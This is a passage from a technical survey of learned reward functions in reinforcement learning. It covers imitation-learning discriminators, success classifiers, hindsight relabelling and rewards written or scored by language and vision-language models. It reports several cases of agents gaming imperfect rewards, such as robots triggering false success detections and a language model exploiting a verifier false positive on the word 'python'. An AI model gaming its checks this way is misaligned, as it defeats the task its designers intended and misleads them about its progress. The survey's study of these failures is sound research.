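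A high score on Hopper is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned much from its demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues found the same problem in a larger study, which trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks. In five of the tasks, episodes ended early when a robot fell or dropped a pen, so longer episodes usually meant better behaviour. The always-positive reward did much better than the others on these tasks when the program ignored what happened after the end of an episode. This advantage disappeared when the program handled endings properly, which suggests that much of it came from the bias.

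The maintainers of imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations and preferences, argue that an algorithm can solve some popular benchmarks by learning only the sign of the reward. In CartPole, the episode ends when a pole falls over, so any constant positive reward teaches the agent to balance it. In MountainCar, the episode ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, so a constant negative reward favours getting there quickly. An algorithm biased towards the right sign can beat an unbiased one on such a task and then fail on a task that needs the opposite sign.

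Researchers can check for this by repeating Kostrikov and colleagues' test with D fixed at 0.5. If the agent still does well, the task can't show how much the method learned from the demonstrations.

### Learning a reward for the end

Choosing the sign to suit each task requires information about the true reward, which the demonstrations were supposed to provide. Kostrikov and colleagues instead have the discriminator score endings too. After the last step of an episode, the program adds an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves. In this state, an extra input is set to 1 and all the other inputs are set to 0. The extra input is 0 in every other state.

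The program adds this state to both the demonstrations and the agent's episodes, so the discriminator can learn whether the demonstrator's episodes end in the same way. If the learned reward there is e, everything after the last step is worth

γe + γ²e + γ³e + … = γe/(1 − γ)

instead of zero.

If e in the three-state example is 0.301, the reward when the agent and demonstrator are equally likely to be in the absorbing state, and the other rewards stay the same, then the state after the goal is worth 29.8. The direct path, which is the one demonstrated, now has the highest return at 30.28, compared with 29.98 for one loop and still only 15.1 for looping forever.

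The same method can discourage falling. If a demonstrator never falls, its recordings contain no absorbing state, so D is close to 0 in that state. With the mixed reward, the agent then receives a negative reward at every step after a fall, so it can't escape penalties by ending the episode.

Kostrikov and colleagues also tried calculating the value of an ending directly from the formula, but found this much less stable than letting the learning algorithm estimate it through its ordinary updates.

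The maintainers of the imitation library object that this repair solves only part of the problem. Designers who end an episode when the robot falls reveal that falling matters, and most real tasks lack such an informative signal. Handling endings properly makes comparisons between algorithms fairer because they can all use that information equally well, but it doesn't show how well any of them would learn without it.

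### Several ways to end

Another weakness appears when an episode can end in success or failure, because both lead to the same absorbing state. Suppose all the cup robot's demonstrations end with the cup on the shelf. The discriminator gives the absorbing state a high reward, and the robot can collect that reward by breaking the cup, which also ends the episode.

The discriminator can still give a low reward to the step that breaks the cup, but one low reward has little effect on a large total. Suppose the agent in the three-state example could also end the episode from state 1 using an action the demonstrator never takes. That action earns 0, but the absorbing state brings the return to 29.8, less than 2% below the return of the direct path. An agent with slightly wrong value estimates could easily choose that action.

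Jena and colleagues proposed using the mixed reward instead, which they call a neutral reward. They compared it with the alternatives on five small grid tasks, using 1,000 demonstrations from a trained agent:

- In Empty, the agent walks to a goal.
- In DoorKey, it finds a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal.
- In GoToDoor, it should open the red door, but opening any of four doors ends the episode.
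- In RedBlueDoors, it should open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door always ends the episode.
- In DistShift, it should reach a goal, but touching lava also ends the episode.

The table shows success rates over 60 test episodes, with 20 from each of three training runs.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
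| Always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant −0.69, no demonstrations | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned reward for the end | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

With a learned reward for the end of an episode, the agent opened the right door in GoToDoor about as often as by chance. This supports the explanation that it couldn't tell good endings from bad ones. But Jena and colleagues used their own version of the method, which had a different learning algorithm from the original and also learned more slowly. The neutral reward's lead over the always-negative one is small, given that there were only three training runs.

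In arguing for neutral rewards, they again assume a perfect discriminator, which now gives R for the demonstrator's action and −R for any other. At the last step, finishing correctly earns R. Looping by alternating between wrong and right actions earns −R + γR − γ²R + … = −R/(1 + γ), which is always worse. Ending the episode with a wrong action earns −R, which is also worse.

The demonstrated path therefore beats these alternatives for an agent that can already follow it. An untrained agent may choose the demonstrator's action less than half the time, in which case it loses reward on average at each step. Quitting can then look better than trying, as it did for the robot that rarely got the cup to the shelf.

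Later tests suggest that this does happen. Wang and Li (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, compared eight reward formulas on six simulated control tasks, where a score of 1 matches the expert. With a GAIL-like discriminator and the PPO learning algorithm, the neutral reward scored about 0 on the walking and hopping tasks Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, while the always-positive reward scored between 1.01 and 1.10. The always-negative reward matched the neutral reward's scores to three decimal places, which would make sense if both taught the robots to fall immediately. On HalfCheetah and Reacher, where episodes have a fixed length, all three rewards did well.

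Wang and Li conclude that the always-positive reward is good enough for typical control tasks and that its bias towards survival may be less common than researchers had thought. But Ant, Hopper and Walker2d all reward long episodes, so testing on them can't show the harm this bias does when the agent should finish. The learning algorithm also affects the results. On another task, BipedalWalker, the neutral reward did poorly with PPO but very well with TD3, which learns repeatedly from stored experience.

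### A small test for the bias

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two tasks that show whether an algorithm is biased towards long or short episodes. In both, the agent can alternate between two states for up to ten steps, or end the episode early by moving from the second state to a third. In EarlyTerm+, every state has a reward of 1, so the agent should keep going. In EarlyTerm−, every state has a reward of −1, so it should end the episode as soon as it can. An algorithm with either bias will do well on one task and badly on the other.

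They ran three public implementations of GAIL on both tasks, with 15 runs each. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third succeeded on EarlyTerm− and failed on EarlyTerm+. All three had access to demonstrations of the best behaviour, so differences in the code determined whether the agent quit or lingered. A published comparison between GAIL and a new method can therefore depend on which implementation of GAIL the researchers used.

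Learning from people's comparisons had a related problem. The implementation that Freire and colleagues tested compared equal-length pieces of behaviour and ignored episode endings. Every piece had the same total reward in these tasks, so the comparisons contained no information about whether the reward should be positive or negative. The learned reward kept its random initial values, and some runs matched the expert while others did no better than chance.

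### Current methods and software

Some newer methods have no discriminator and learn the value of each action directly from demonstrations, but they can still have this bias. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) found in *LS-IQ* that a leading method of this kind, IQ-Learn, still treated ended episodes as worth zero. In a simple navigation task where entering a red area ended the episode, IQ-Learn penalised that ending too little, and the agent often failed to reach its goal.

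Their own method, LS-IQ, aims for a fixed high reward on the demonstrator's steps and a fixed low reward on the agent's, so the value of an ending can be calculated. With a low reward of −2 and γ = 0.99, an ending reached by the agent is worth −2/(1 − 0.99) = −200. On a simulated humanoid, the method learned the task when it used this calculated value. Without it, the average estimate for steps that ended an episode was only −2 to −6, and some runs failed. In the failed runs, the estimated value of carrying on was about as low as that of falling, or lower. *RAPID* (2025) uses LS-IQ, including its treatment of endings, to train a drone to fly at high speed using a camera.

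Other recent work still uses the older reward formulas. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) had a language model write new formulas from four existing ones, including the always-positive, always-negative and mixed forms. They trained an agent with each candidate and kept the formulas whose agents behaved most like the demonstrator. The best formula outperformed the existing ones on other tasks, which they attribute to a more informative learning signal.

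They fixed episodes at 1,000 steps for the simulated robots, which removes the incentive to quit or linger. But they let episode length vary for a set of small video games, because fixing it made performance much worse. The search for new formulas took place in one of these games, a version of Space Invaders, where the always-positive formula was the best of the original four. A bias towards survival could explain part of that result, since staying alive gives the player more time to score.

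Fixed-length episodes also avoid the problem of several endings. If the robot breaks the cup and the recording continues, the broken cup appears in the discriminator's input at every remaining step, whereas an absorbing state would hide it. But the agent then spends part of its training in situations where its actions no longer matter.

By default, the imitation library now stops with an error if a user tries to train GAIL, AIRL or a reward learned from preferences on variable-length episodes. Users can override this check, and the maintainers accept an exception when the ending reveals little about a difficult task, such as when a robot has to solve a Rubik's cube and the episode ends if the robot falls over. The check doesn't apply to behaviour cloning or DAgger, because they train an agent to copy individual actions, not to maximise a total reward that it could increase by quitting or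 lingering.

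## Can examples of the finished task replace a reward function?

Examples of the finished task can replace a handwritten reward function, but usually only if someone or something keeps correcting the model that detects success, because training leads the robot towards outcomes that the model wrongly classifies as successes. A person who can't steer a robot arm can still provide examples by putting a cup on a shelf by hand and photographing it. The photographs show the intended result, and the robot learns how to reach it by trial and error.

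### Turning photographs into a reward

In the simplest version, the user supplies pictures of the task finished and unfinished, and a neural network called a success classifier is trained to tell them apart. During reinforcement learning, the classifier outputs a probability p that each new camera image shows the finished task, and the program turns p into a reward.

One option is to give a reward of 1 when p is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. *PAKT* (2026) describes robots that learn four assembly tasks this way, with a separate classifier for each task and a threshold of 0.85. This reward is learned but still sparse. Another option is ln p, which rises from −4.6 at p = 0.01 to −0.7 at p = 0.5. It can guide the robot before the first success if p rises gradually. But ln p is never positive, so like the always-negative reward from a discriminator, it can teach the robot to end the episode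 early if that is possible.

### Rare successes and common mistakes

Suppose the robot visits 100,000 states early in training, and the task is done in 0.1% of them. The classifier recognises all 100 successes but also wrongly accepts 1% of the other 99,900 states, or 999 false positives. Only 100 of the 1,099 rewarded states, about 9%, are real successes. The classifier still labels about 99% of the states correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test would make it look reliable.

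If q is the share of visited states that are real successes, and f is the share of the rest that the classifier wrongly accepts, then

share of rewarded states that are real = q / (q + f(1 − q))

| Real successes among visited states | f = 1% | f = 0.1% | f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 10% | 92% | 99% | 99.9% |

The pattern suggested by the table, that the problem shrinks as the robot improves, holds only if f stays the same. Training changes which states the robot visits, favouring those that earn reward. Suppose the classifier mistakes a gripper held close to the camera for a cup on the shelf, and the episode ends at the first reward. At γ = 0.99, moving the gripper to the camera on step 5 gives a return of 0.96, while placing the cup on step 30 gives 0.75. A robot that could do both would learn to move its gripper to the camera, and nearly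 all its rewards would then be false.

An error does more harm when the agent can trigger it reliably. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of language-model training with imperfect checks, reports that a false positive triggered by the word "python" cut the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 85.6% to 0.6%. It also reports that the model did not exploit another false positive that occurred only half the time.

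To remove the errors in advance, a designer would have to collect enough pictures of failure to cover every kind of state the robot might reach, but nobody knows before training which odd poses it will discover.

### Using the agent's own states as failures

In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) proposed VICE, which collects these failures automatically. Like GAIL and AIRL, it alternates between updating the classifier and the policy, but its classifier compares the agent's states with the user's examples of the finished task rather than with full demonstrations.

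If the agent finds a pose that the classifier wrongly accepts, that pose soon becomes common in the agent's records and the classifier learns to reject it. Real successes also enter the records as failures, but they appear among the user's examples too. With enough data, the best scores follow the same formula as for GAIL's discriminator. If a raised gripper makes up 20% of the agent's states and none of the examples, it scores 0/(0 + 0.2) = 0. If a cup in the middle of the shelf makes up 10% of both the agent's states and the examples, it scores 0.1/(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.5.

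A cup at the left end of the shelf would also score 0 if no example showed one there, even if the user would be happy with it. A neural network may give similar pictures similar scores, which reduces the problem, but the examples still need to cover the range of acceptable results.

VICE also changes what the agent maximises. It treats "the task is done" as an event with some probability at each step, and the designer chooses whether the event should happen at every step, at one particular step or at least once. If the probabilities over three steps are p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

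P(every step) = p₁p₂p₃

P(at least once) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

Suppose one three-step attempt hovers near the shelf, with a 0.3 probability of the event at each step, and another has probabilities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.99. The first attempt is better under the "every step" goal (0.027 against 0.0001), but the second is better under the "at least once" goal (0.99 against 0.66). Holding a tray level is an "every step" task, while delivering a cup is an "at least once" task. The agent never has to observe for certain that the event happened.

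Fu and colleagues tested VICE on three simulated tasks: steering a point through a maze (with 1,000 success states supplied), walking a four-legged robot to a spot three metres away (500), and pushing an object to a target with a robot arm (10,000). They also trained comparison agents with a fixed classifier, whose failure examples came from a random policy, and with a true reward signal that gave 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table shows the average final distance to the goal over five runs, so lower is better.

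| Task | Event should happen | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Every step | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Maze | At least once | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged robot | Every step | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Four-legged robot | At least once | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Pushing | Every step | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pushing | At least once | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

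With the fixed classifier, the four-legged robot finished about as far from the goal as it started, or farther. VICE beat the true signal on the two harder tasks, probably because its score rises as the agent gets closer to the goal, while the true signal stays at zero until the agent arrives. The true signal's results for the four-legged robot varied a lot between runs, so the pushing comparison is more convincing. On pushing, VICE also did about as well as a handcrafted reward based on the distances between arm, object and target, which a designer could calculate only if the object's position was known.

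*SERL* (2024), a software package for training physical robots, offers VICE as an alternative to a fixed classifier for the same reason. But few users would want to take 10,000 pictures, and the original method also needed millions of practice steps.

### Asking the user to check a few states

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, reduced both problems enough to train a real robot arm from camera images. Their version of VICE reuses stored experience, so the robot needs less practice. At regular intervals, the user also labels whether an image from the robot's experience shows the finished task.

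The program shows the user the image with the highest success score since the last query. It is more common to query the images whose classification is least certain, but Singh and colleagues found that this worked less well. They wanted to remove false positives, which occur only among images the classifier accepts. If the user confirms a success, the program adds the image to the examples. Otherwise it needs to do nothing, because VICE already treats the robot's states as failures.

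The classifier also has to give useful scores for states between failure and success, but a neural network's scores tend to jump abruptly from one extreme to the other. To smooth the scores, the program trains the classifier on blended images. For example, a blend of 70% success image and 30% failure image has a target score of 0.7.

Training for each task started with 80 pictures of a successful outcome. The table compares four ways of learning the reward by the success rate of each trained policy over ten trials.

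| Task | Questions to the user | Training time | Fixed classifier | Questions only | VICE only | VICE and questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 1.5 hours | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 3 hours | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The user labelled only one image every 250 or 500 steps. Ten trials of a policy provide little evidence of how much results vary between training runs, but simulated tests with five runs per method support the ranking. On a door-opening task with ten initial example images, the combined method succeeded almost every time in all five runs, while VICE alone and questions alone each failed in some runs.

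The book task also shows an advantage of a classifier over a single goal picture. The shelf had several empty slots, and the examples showed books in more than one of them. The trained robot usually chose the slot nearest its starting position. With a single goal picture, it would have gone to the same slot every time. On the cloth task, a handwritten reward for moving the gripper to the right place also failed, because the robot moved there in a straight line without draping the cloth.

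### Counting a failure as success at something else

An agent learns nothing from even a perfect success signal until it succeeds. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski et al., 2017) introduced a way to learn from failed attempts without adding hints.

The method trains a goal-conditioned policy, which takes a goal as input alongside the state. The same policy might receive "cup at the left end of the shelf" in one episode and "cup in the middle" in the next. The reward is −1 at each step until the agent meets the current goal.

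Suppose the goal is to put the cup at the left end, but the robot puts it in the middle. Every step earns −1. The program stores the original episode and a copy in which the goal was the middle. In the copy, the last step earns 0 because the attempt succeeded. This relabelling is valid because the goal affected which movements the robot chose but not what those movements did to the cup. The learning algorithm must be able to learn from actions chosen for a different goal.

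Relabelling helped a lot in a small puzzle where the agent sees a row of bits and can flip one per step to match a target row. A standard algorithm learned the puzzle only up to 13 bits, which have 8,192 possible arrangements. With relabelling, it learned up to 50 bits, which have about 10¹⁵. Seeking out unfamiliar states wouldn't be enough, because there are far too many to visit. But every failed attempt is an example of how to reach some arrangement, and the network can apply what it learns to others.

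Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The standard algorithm solved none of these tasks, while the version with relabelling solved all three almost perfectly. The best substitute goals were positions that the object reached later in the same episode. Rewards based on the distance to the target failed on every task, with or without relabelling. In some of these runs, the arm learned not to touch the box because an imprecise push could reduce its reward.

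The lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials on a physical robot. After retraining with small random errors in the box's position, it succeeded in all five.

Relabelling helps only if the agent's attempts produce varied results. If the robot never moves the box, every relabelled goal is to leave the box where it is. In the lifting task, the researchers could at first train a policy only by starting half the episodes with the box in the gripper. They later found that placing some targets on the table also worked.

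Relabelling also requires people to supply the goals, a test for whether a state meets a goal, and a rule for finding a goal that a given state meets. In the robot experiments, a goal was a position for the object, and the test was whether the object was close enough to it, so a cup lying on its side in the right place would pass. For the lock that opens after 20 correct presses and gives no other feedback, relabelling could teach an agent to enter any code it was given, but not which code opens the lock.

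### When the classifier also stops the episode

On a physical robot, the same classifier often gives the reward and ends the episode. This saves a person from watching every attempt, but it makes a false positive more harmful. The program treats the wrongly accepted state as a real ending and records a success, with nothing to show that the task was unfinished.

Frequent checks also give a classifier many chances to be wrong. With a 1% error rate and independent errors, the chance of at least one false stop in 100 images is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Requiring two accepted images in a row would cut this to about 1%, but consecutive images look almost the same, so their errors usually aren't independent.

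If the robot receives a reward of −1 for each step before success is detected, a false detection also ends the penalties. Suppose the time limit is 240 steps and rewards are not discounted. A real success on step 100 returns −99, running out of time returns −240, and a false success on step 40 returns −39. The robot therefore gets a higher return by triggering a false success early than by finishing the task later, which the designers did not intend.

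*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) measured such errors on a real robot arm. It used pretrained vision-language models instead of classifiers fitted to a user's pictures, but they controlled the reward and the end of each attempt in the same way. One of these models, RoboReward, often gave the highest score when the robot moved the wrong object. Of the 51 successes it reported during training, only 6 (12%) were real. The false reports reset the task too soon and reinforced the wrong behaviour.

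The robot's success rate still rose from 20% to 55%. With Robometer, the judge that Liang and colleagues built, there were 18 real successes and no false ones, and the rate rose to 85%. The two judges also gave different rewards during each attempt, so false stops may not explain the whole gap. In a second task, the robot moved on to the next stage after a success in the first. RoboReward often counted it as a success when corn landed near a pot instead of in it, and the robot's success rate stayed at 20%.

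Robometer doesn't avoid errors on every task. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that on a simulated drawer task, Robometer's test for stopping accepted 89% of attempts that opened the wrong drawer and 73% of successful ones.

As a safeguard, the classifier in *EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) stops the robot only after two consecutive images score above 0.95. A person can also confirm a success, and only these confirmed successes are added to the classifier's success examples. If the classifier could add successes it had labeled itself, a confident mistake would become a training example that encourages further mistakes. The drawback is that some real successes count as failures because nobody confirmed them.

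They also found that a classifier can become less reliable when the scene changes. They changed the scene twice while a robot learned to push a piece of candy. A fixed classifier's agreement with the human confirmations fell and stayed low, while the updated classifier's agreement recovered each time and ended at about 96%. These figures come from one run and don't measure how many episodes ended by mistake.

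### Rewarding the steps that led to success

A reliable success signal can also help an agent work out which earlier steps mattered. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, do this by sorting the agent's past episodes into successes and failures. The reward for a step is then

outcome reward + λ × ln(share of successes with this step / share of failures with this step)

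where λ sets the weight of the extra term and a limit β keeps the logarithm between −β and β. Here a "step" means taking a particular action in a particular state at a particular time.

Suppose the robot gripped the cup firmly in 90% of its successes and 30% of its failures. The logarithm of that ratio is ln 3, so a firm grip earns a bonus of about 1.1. A loose grip occurred in the other 10% of successes and 70% of failures, so it gets ln(1/7), or about −1.9. A later movement that is equally common in successes and failures gets zero. The agent therefore receives credit for a firm grip immediately, without waiting for the cup to reach the shelf.

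Camera images rarely repeat exactly, so the program can't count steps this way on a real robot. Instead, it trains a classifier to distinguish steps in successful episodes from steps in failed ones. If the classifier trains on equal amounts of both and outputs f, the ratio is f/(1 − f), so an output of 0.75 again gives a ratio of 3. The classifier keeps training as new episodes arrive, so each new success adds to the behaviour that earns a bonus.

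These bonuses don't come from potentials, but Tsao and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises the combined reward also maximises the success rate, if actions have predictable results and the program uses exact counts. If a failed attempt shares steps with a recorded success, every step after the last shared one earns the lowest possible bonus. Had the agent continued as in the recorded success, each step would have earned at least as much, and finishing would have added 1. If the attempt shares no steps with any recorded success, any successful attempt from the same start still earns more. A failing policy therefore can't be the best one where success is possible. This argument doesn't hold when results are random, because a lucky throw that once landed the cup on the shelf may not work again.

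The main tests of the method used robot policies that had already learned from demonstrations. Across 16 simulated kitchen tasks, the method either needed at most about half as much practice as the outcome reward alone or reached a clearly higher success rate. On three other simulated tasks, it reached about 90% success, while the outcome reward alone brought no improvement. It also roughly halved the practice a large pretrained robot model needed to reach 90% on four tasks where the model had started at 10% to 30%.

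On a physical arm, the method succeeded more than 80% of the time on three tasks: putting corn in a pot, opening a drawer and covering a knife with a cloth. The outcome reward alone did not improve the policy on the first two. Each success rate came from 20 attempts.

The advantage depends on what the agent starts with. When agents learned from scratch with 200 successful demonstrations, the method beat the outcome reward alone but only tied with GAIL, which used the demonstrations and no outcome reward. Tsao and colleagues suggest that the tasks were simple enough that the demonstrations showed what success looked like. In another test, mixing some successes into the failures slowed learning, so knowing what to avoid also helped.

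The method still needs a separate way to tell which episodes succeeded. The simulators labeled successes in most of the tests, and a person labeled them for the physical arm. If a faulty success classifier did this instead, it would count some failed episodes as successes, and the robot would receive bonuses for the steps that led to those false positives.

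## Can a model turn a user's instruction into a reward?

A model can turn an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" into a reward that trains a capable agent, although most of the strongest results also relied on a separate, human-written test of success. An instruction takes far less effort to supply than photographs or demonstrations, but it leaves out more, which the model has to fill in. The model can produce the reward by writing a reward function as code, or by scoring camera images of a robot or the work of a software agent.

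### Writing reward code

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, handed the usual trial and error of reward design to the language model GPT-4. Their program works as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator code that defines the state, such as the positions of the robot's fingertips.
2. It writes 16 reward functions.
3. The program trains a policy on each function that runs without errors.
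4. The program measures every policy on the task metric and keeps the reward function with the best result.
5. GPT-4 receives that function, with a record of how each of its terms and the task metric changed during training, and writes 16 revised versions.

The search writes 16 reward functions in each of five rounds, and the researchers ran it five times per task, so it could try up to 400 functions per task. Writing 16 at a time protects against bugs. Even if each function had a 70% chance of crashing, the chance that all 16 would crash is only 0.3%. Recording each reward term separately helps because the metric shows how well a policy did but not why.

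In one published example, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target angle. The first version of the reward increased with the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip, so the hand got more reward for keeping its fingers away. A revision replaced the distance d with exp(−10d), which is highest at contact. It also added a penalty for spinning the object too fast, but this penalty is largest just above the speed limit and close to zero at much higher speeds. The search can keep a faulty term like this one if the policy still scores well.

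Ma and colleagues tested the method on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Its rewards matched or beat those written by the benchmarks' designers on all nine tasks in one set and 15 of 20 in another (83% overall). The average improvement was 52% on a scale that compares each reward with the human one. The human rewards had an advantage because the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for them. But the method also had one, because its search had scored many candidate rewards on the same metric used for the comparison, while the human rewards were not revised.

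### The score that picks the winner

Eureka selects among GPT-4's candidate reward functions using the benchmark's own measure of success. On the 20 tasks in the second set, this measure was 1 for success and 0 otherwise. People had therefore already written a sparse reward, and GPT-4 added the dense guidance that made the tasks learnable. The user's instruction goes into the prompt, but the selection depends on the metric. If the user asks for a gentle push and the metric measures only where the package ends up, Eureka can select a reward that trains the robot to throw the package.

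*R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) improved the search but kept this way of choosing. Eureka revises only the best function from the latest round, even if an earlier round produced a better one. R²E keeps a pool of the five best functions so far. It uses separate prompts to have a language model generate unfamiliar reward terms, make cautious adjustments to the current best function, and combine two good functions. It requests fewer unfamiliar terms as the search goes on.

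On six simulated tasks, R²E averaged 2.49 on a scale where the sparse reward scores 0 and the human reward scores 1. Eureka, run with the same language model, averaged 1.46. Much of the gap comes from one task, opening a cabinet, where the human reward did so badly that R²E scored about eight times as high. Without that task, the averages are about 1.36 for R²E and 1.13 for Eureka.

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (RDA; Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) replaced the metric with a model's judgment of videos. RDA uses GPT-5 to split the instruction into subtasks and write several reward functions, each with a term for every subtask. It trains a policy on each function, records videos, and has GPT-5 score every subtask from 0 to 1 and explain the score. RDA selects the function with the highest average score, and GPT-5 uses the explanations to revise both the code and the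 list of subtasks.

In one task, a humanoid robot had to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. Under an early policy, the robot moved the package there by leaning on it with its torso. GPT-5 scored the subtask of placing both hands on the package at 0.5 and noted the weak hand contact. It then multiplied the reward for moving the package by the contact of whichever hand was touching less, so the robot earned nothing from that term unless both hands were touching the package. The robot already succeeded every time early in the search, but its instruction-following score rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the later rounds.

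The table compares RDA with Eureka and with the benchmarks' own dense rewards on 12 tabletop tasks and four humanoid tasks.

| Reward | Tabletop: follows instruction | Tabletop: success | Humanoid: follows instruction | Humanoid: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, dense | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

The success rates come from the benchmarks, but GPT-4.1 graded how well each policy followed the instruction. RDA searched for behaviour that a different OpenAI model judged to be right, and the two models may overlook the same faults. The change from leaning to pushing is easy to see in the videos, so RDA's advantage is probably real, but its size is less certain.

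Lee and colleagues also found that using eight candidate reward functions per round instead of one raised success on two hard tasks from 0.20 to 1.0. Each candidate needs its own training run, so a tabletop search with four candidates per round for five rounds, at 50 million steps per policy, takes a billion simulated steps.

With RDA, the user expresses their intention only through the instruction, and a model has to interpret that instruction twice, first to write the code and then to judge the result. Splitting a task into subtasks can also distort it. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from throwing it at the hoop.

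### Comparing a picture with a sentence

Reward code needs quantities such as the position of the cup, which a simulator provides but a robot in a real kitchen usually has to estimate. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can produce a reward directly from camera images.

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, did this with CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP has one network for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and training brings the lists for matching pictures and captions closer together. The reward for a state is the cosine similarity between its image and the instruction:

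reward = (text · image) / (‖text‖ × ‖image‖)

The cosine similarity of the two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Much of an image, such as the colour of the floor, has nothing to do with the task, so the method can also use a second description, of the ordinary state. For the instruction "a humanoid robot kneeling", the second description was "a humanoid robot". The method then gives less weight to features of the image that don't lie along the direction from the second description to the first.

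With one sentence per task, a simulated humanoid learned five of eight poses with a 100% success rate: kneeling, sitting in a lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It managed hands on hips 64% of the time, and never learned to stand on one leg or cross its arms. One team member judged the videos, counting an attempt as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of it. Rocamonde and colleagues attribute the failures to known weaknesses of models like CLIP, including poor spatial reasoning. The humanoid learned the five poses only with the largest public version of CLIP.

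The pictures also had to look realistic. When the task was to drive a car up a hill, the agent failed with the standard line drawing but succeeded after the researchers added textures to the car and the mountain.

Rewarding the robot at each step with a similarity score that stays positive suits holding a pose, but in a task that ends on success, the robot could delay finishing to collect more reward. *RoboCLIP* (2023) instead scores the whole attempt by comparing a video of it with a description or a single demonstration. This avoids rewarding each extra step, but it makes the reward sparse again.

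### What a robot reward model's number means

Newer models learn from recordings of many robots doing many tasks. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts 114 methods by what each output represents. An output of 0.8 from one model can mean something quite different from the same output from another.

| Output | Question | Example | What can go wrong |
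|---|---|---|---|
| Success or a grade | Is the task done? | RoboReward grades a finished attempt from 1 to 5 | It can reject only the kinds of failure covered in training |
| Progress | How far along is it? | ReWiND | The score may follow elapsed time |
| Preference | Which attempt is better? | One output of Robometer | It gives an order, not a fixed level |
| Time or reward still to come | How will the rest go? | A prediction of the seconds left | The answer depends on how the robot will act next |

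Robometer uses one model to predict progress, success and preference. Its training data contain more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including failed and clumsy attempts. Most large collections contain mainly successes, so other models need artificial failures. ReWiND learns from successful videos played backwards, with falling progress scores, but a cup slipping and falling doesn't look like a reversed video of someone lifting it. RoboReward's training data include recordings that stop early and recordings paired with the wrong instruction. Neither closely resembles an attempt that puts the right cup on the wrong shelf.

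Using a progress score directly as the reward can also encourage a robot to stop just short of finishing. Suppose progress rises evenly from 0 to 1 over 20 steps and success ends the episode. If the robot earns its current progress at every step, finishing gives an undiscounted return of 10.5, while stopping at 0.9 and waiting until step 100 gives about 82. Using progress as a potential, as FLORA does, removes this incentive.

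Some models estimate the change in progress directly. Robo-Dopamine compares images from before and after a movement and returns a score from −1 to 1. A positive score is the fraction of the remaining distance gained, and a negative score is the fraction of existing progress lost. Starting from 60% progress, a score of 0.5 raises the total to 80%, and a score of −0.5 then lowers it to 40%. This keeps the total between 0% and 100%, but errors can build up over a long chain of comparisons.

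How accurate the model must be depends on how its scores are used. To choose the best of ten recorded attempts, it only has to rank them correctly. But a robot that trains on the scores will also learn to exploit errors in them, and tests of these models show that ranking attempts well doesn't guarantee a good reward at each step.

The user states a goal in a sentence, which the model interprets based on the examples and labels it was trained on. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that most of these models take their goals in words, which often leave out the physical details of a task. For example, "Put the cup on the shelf" doesn't specify how hard the robot may set it down. A goal image or a demonstration can show more, but it may mislead the model when the camera or the objects change. A single image also leaves out some information.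 A cup held above the table could be moving toward the shelf or back from it, so the model may need earlier frames to tell whether the robot is making progress or undoing it.

### One score for a hundred steps

Agents built on language models can browse websites, operate programs and write software. Their final results are often easier to check than a robot's, because a program can test whether a file exists or a booking appears in a database.

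The difficulty is the length of the task. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, describe agents that work by clicking and typing on a screen for 50 to 200 steps and typically earn 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. A common training method, GRPO, makes several attempts at the same task and compares them:

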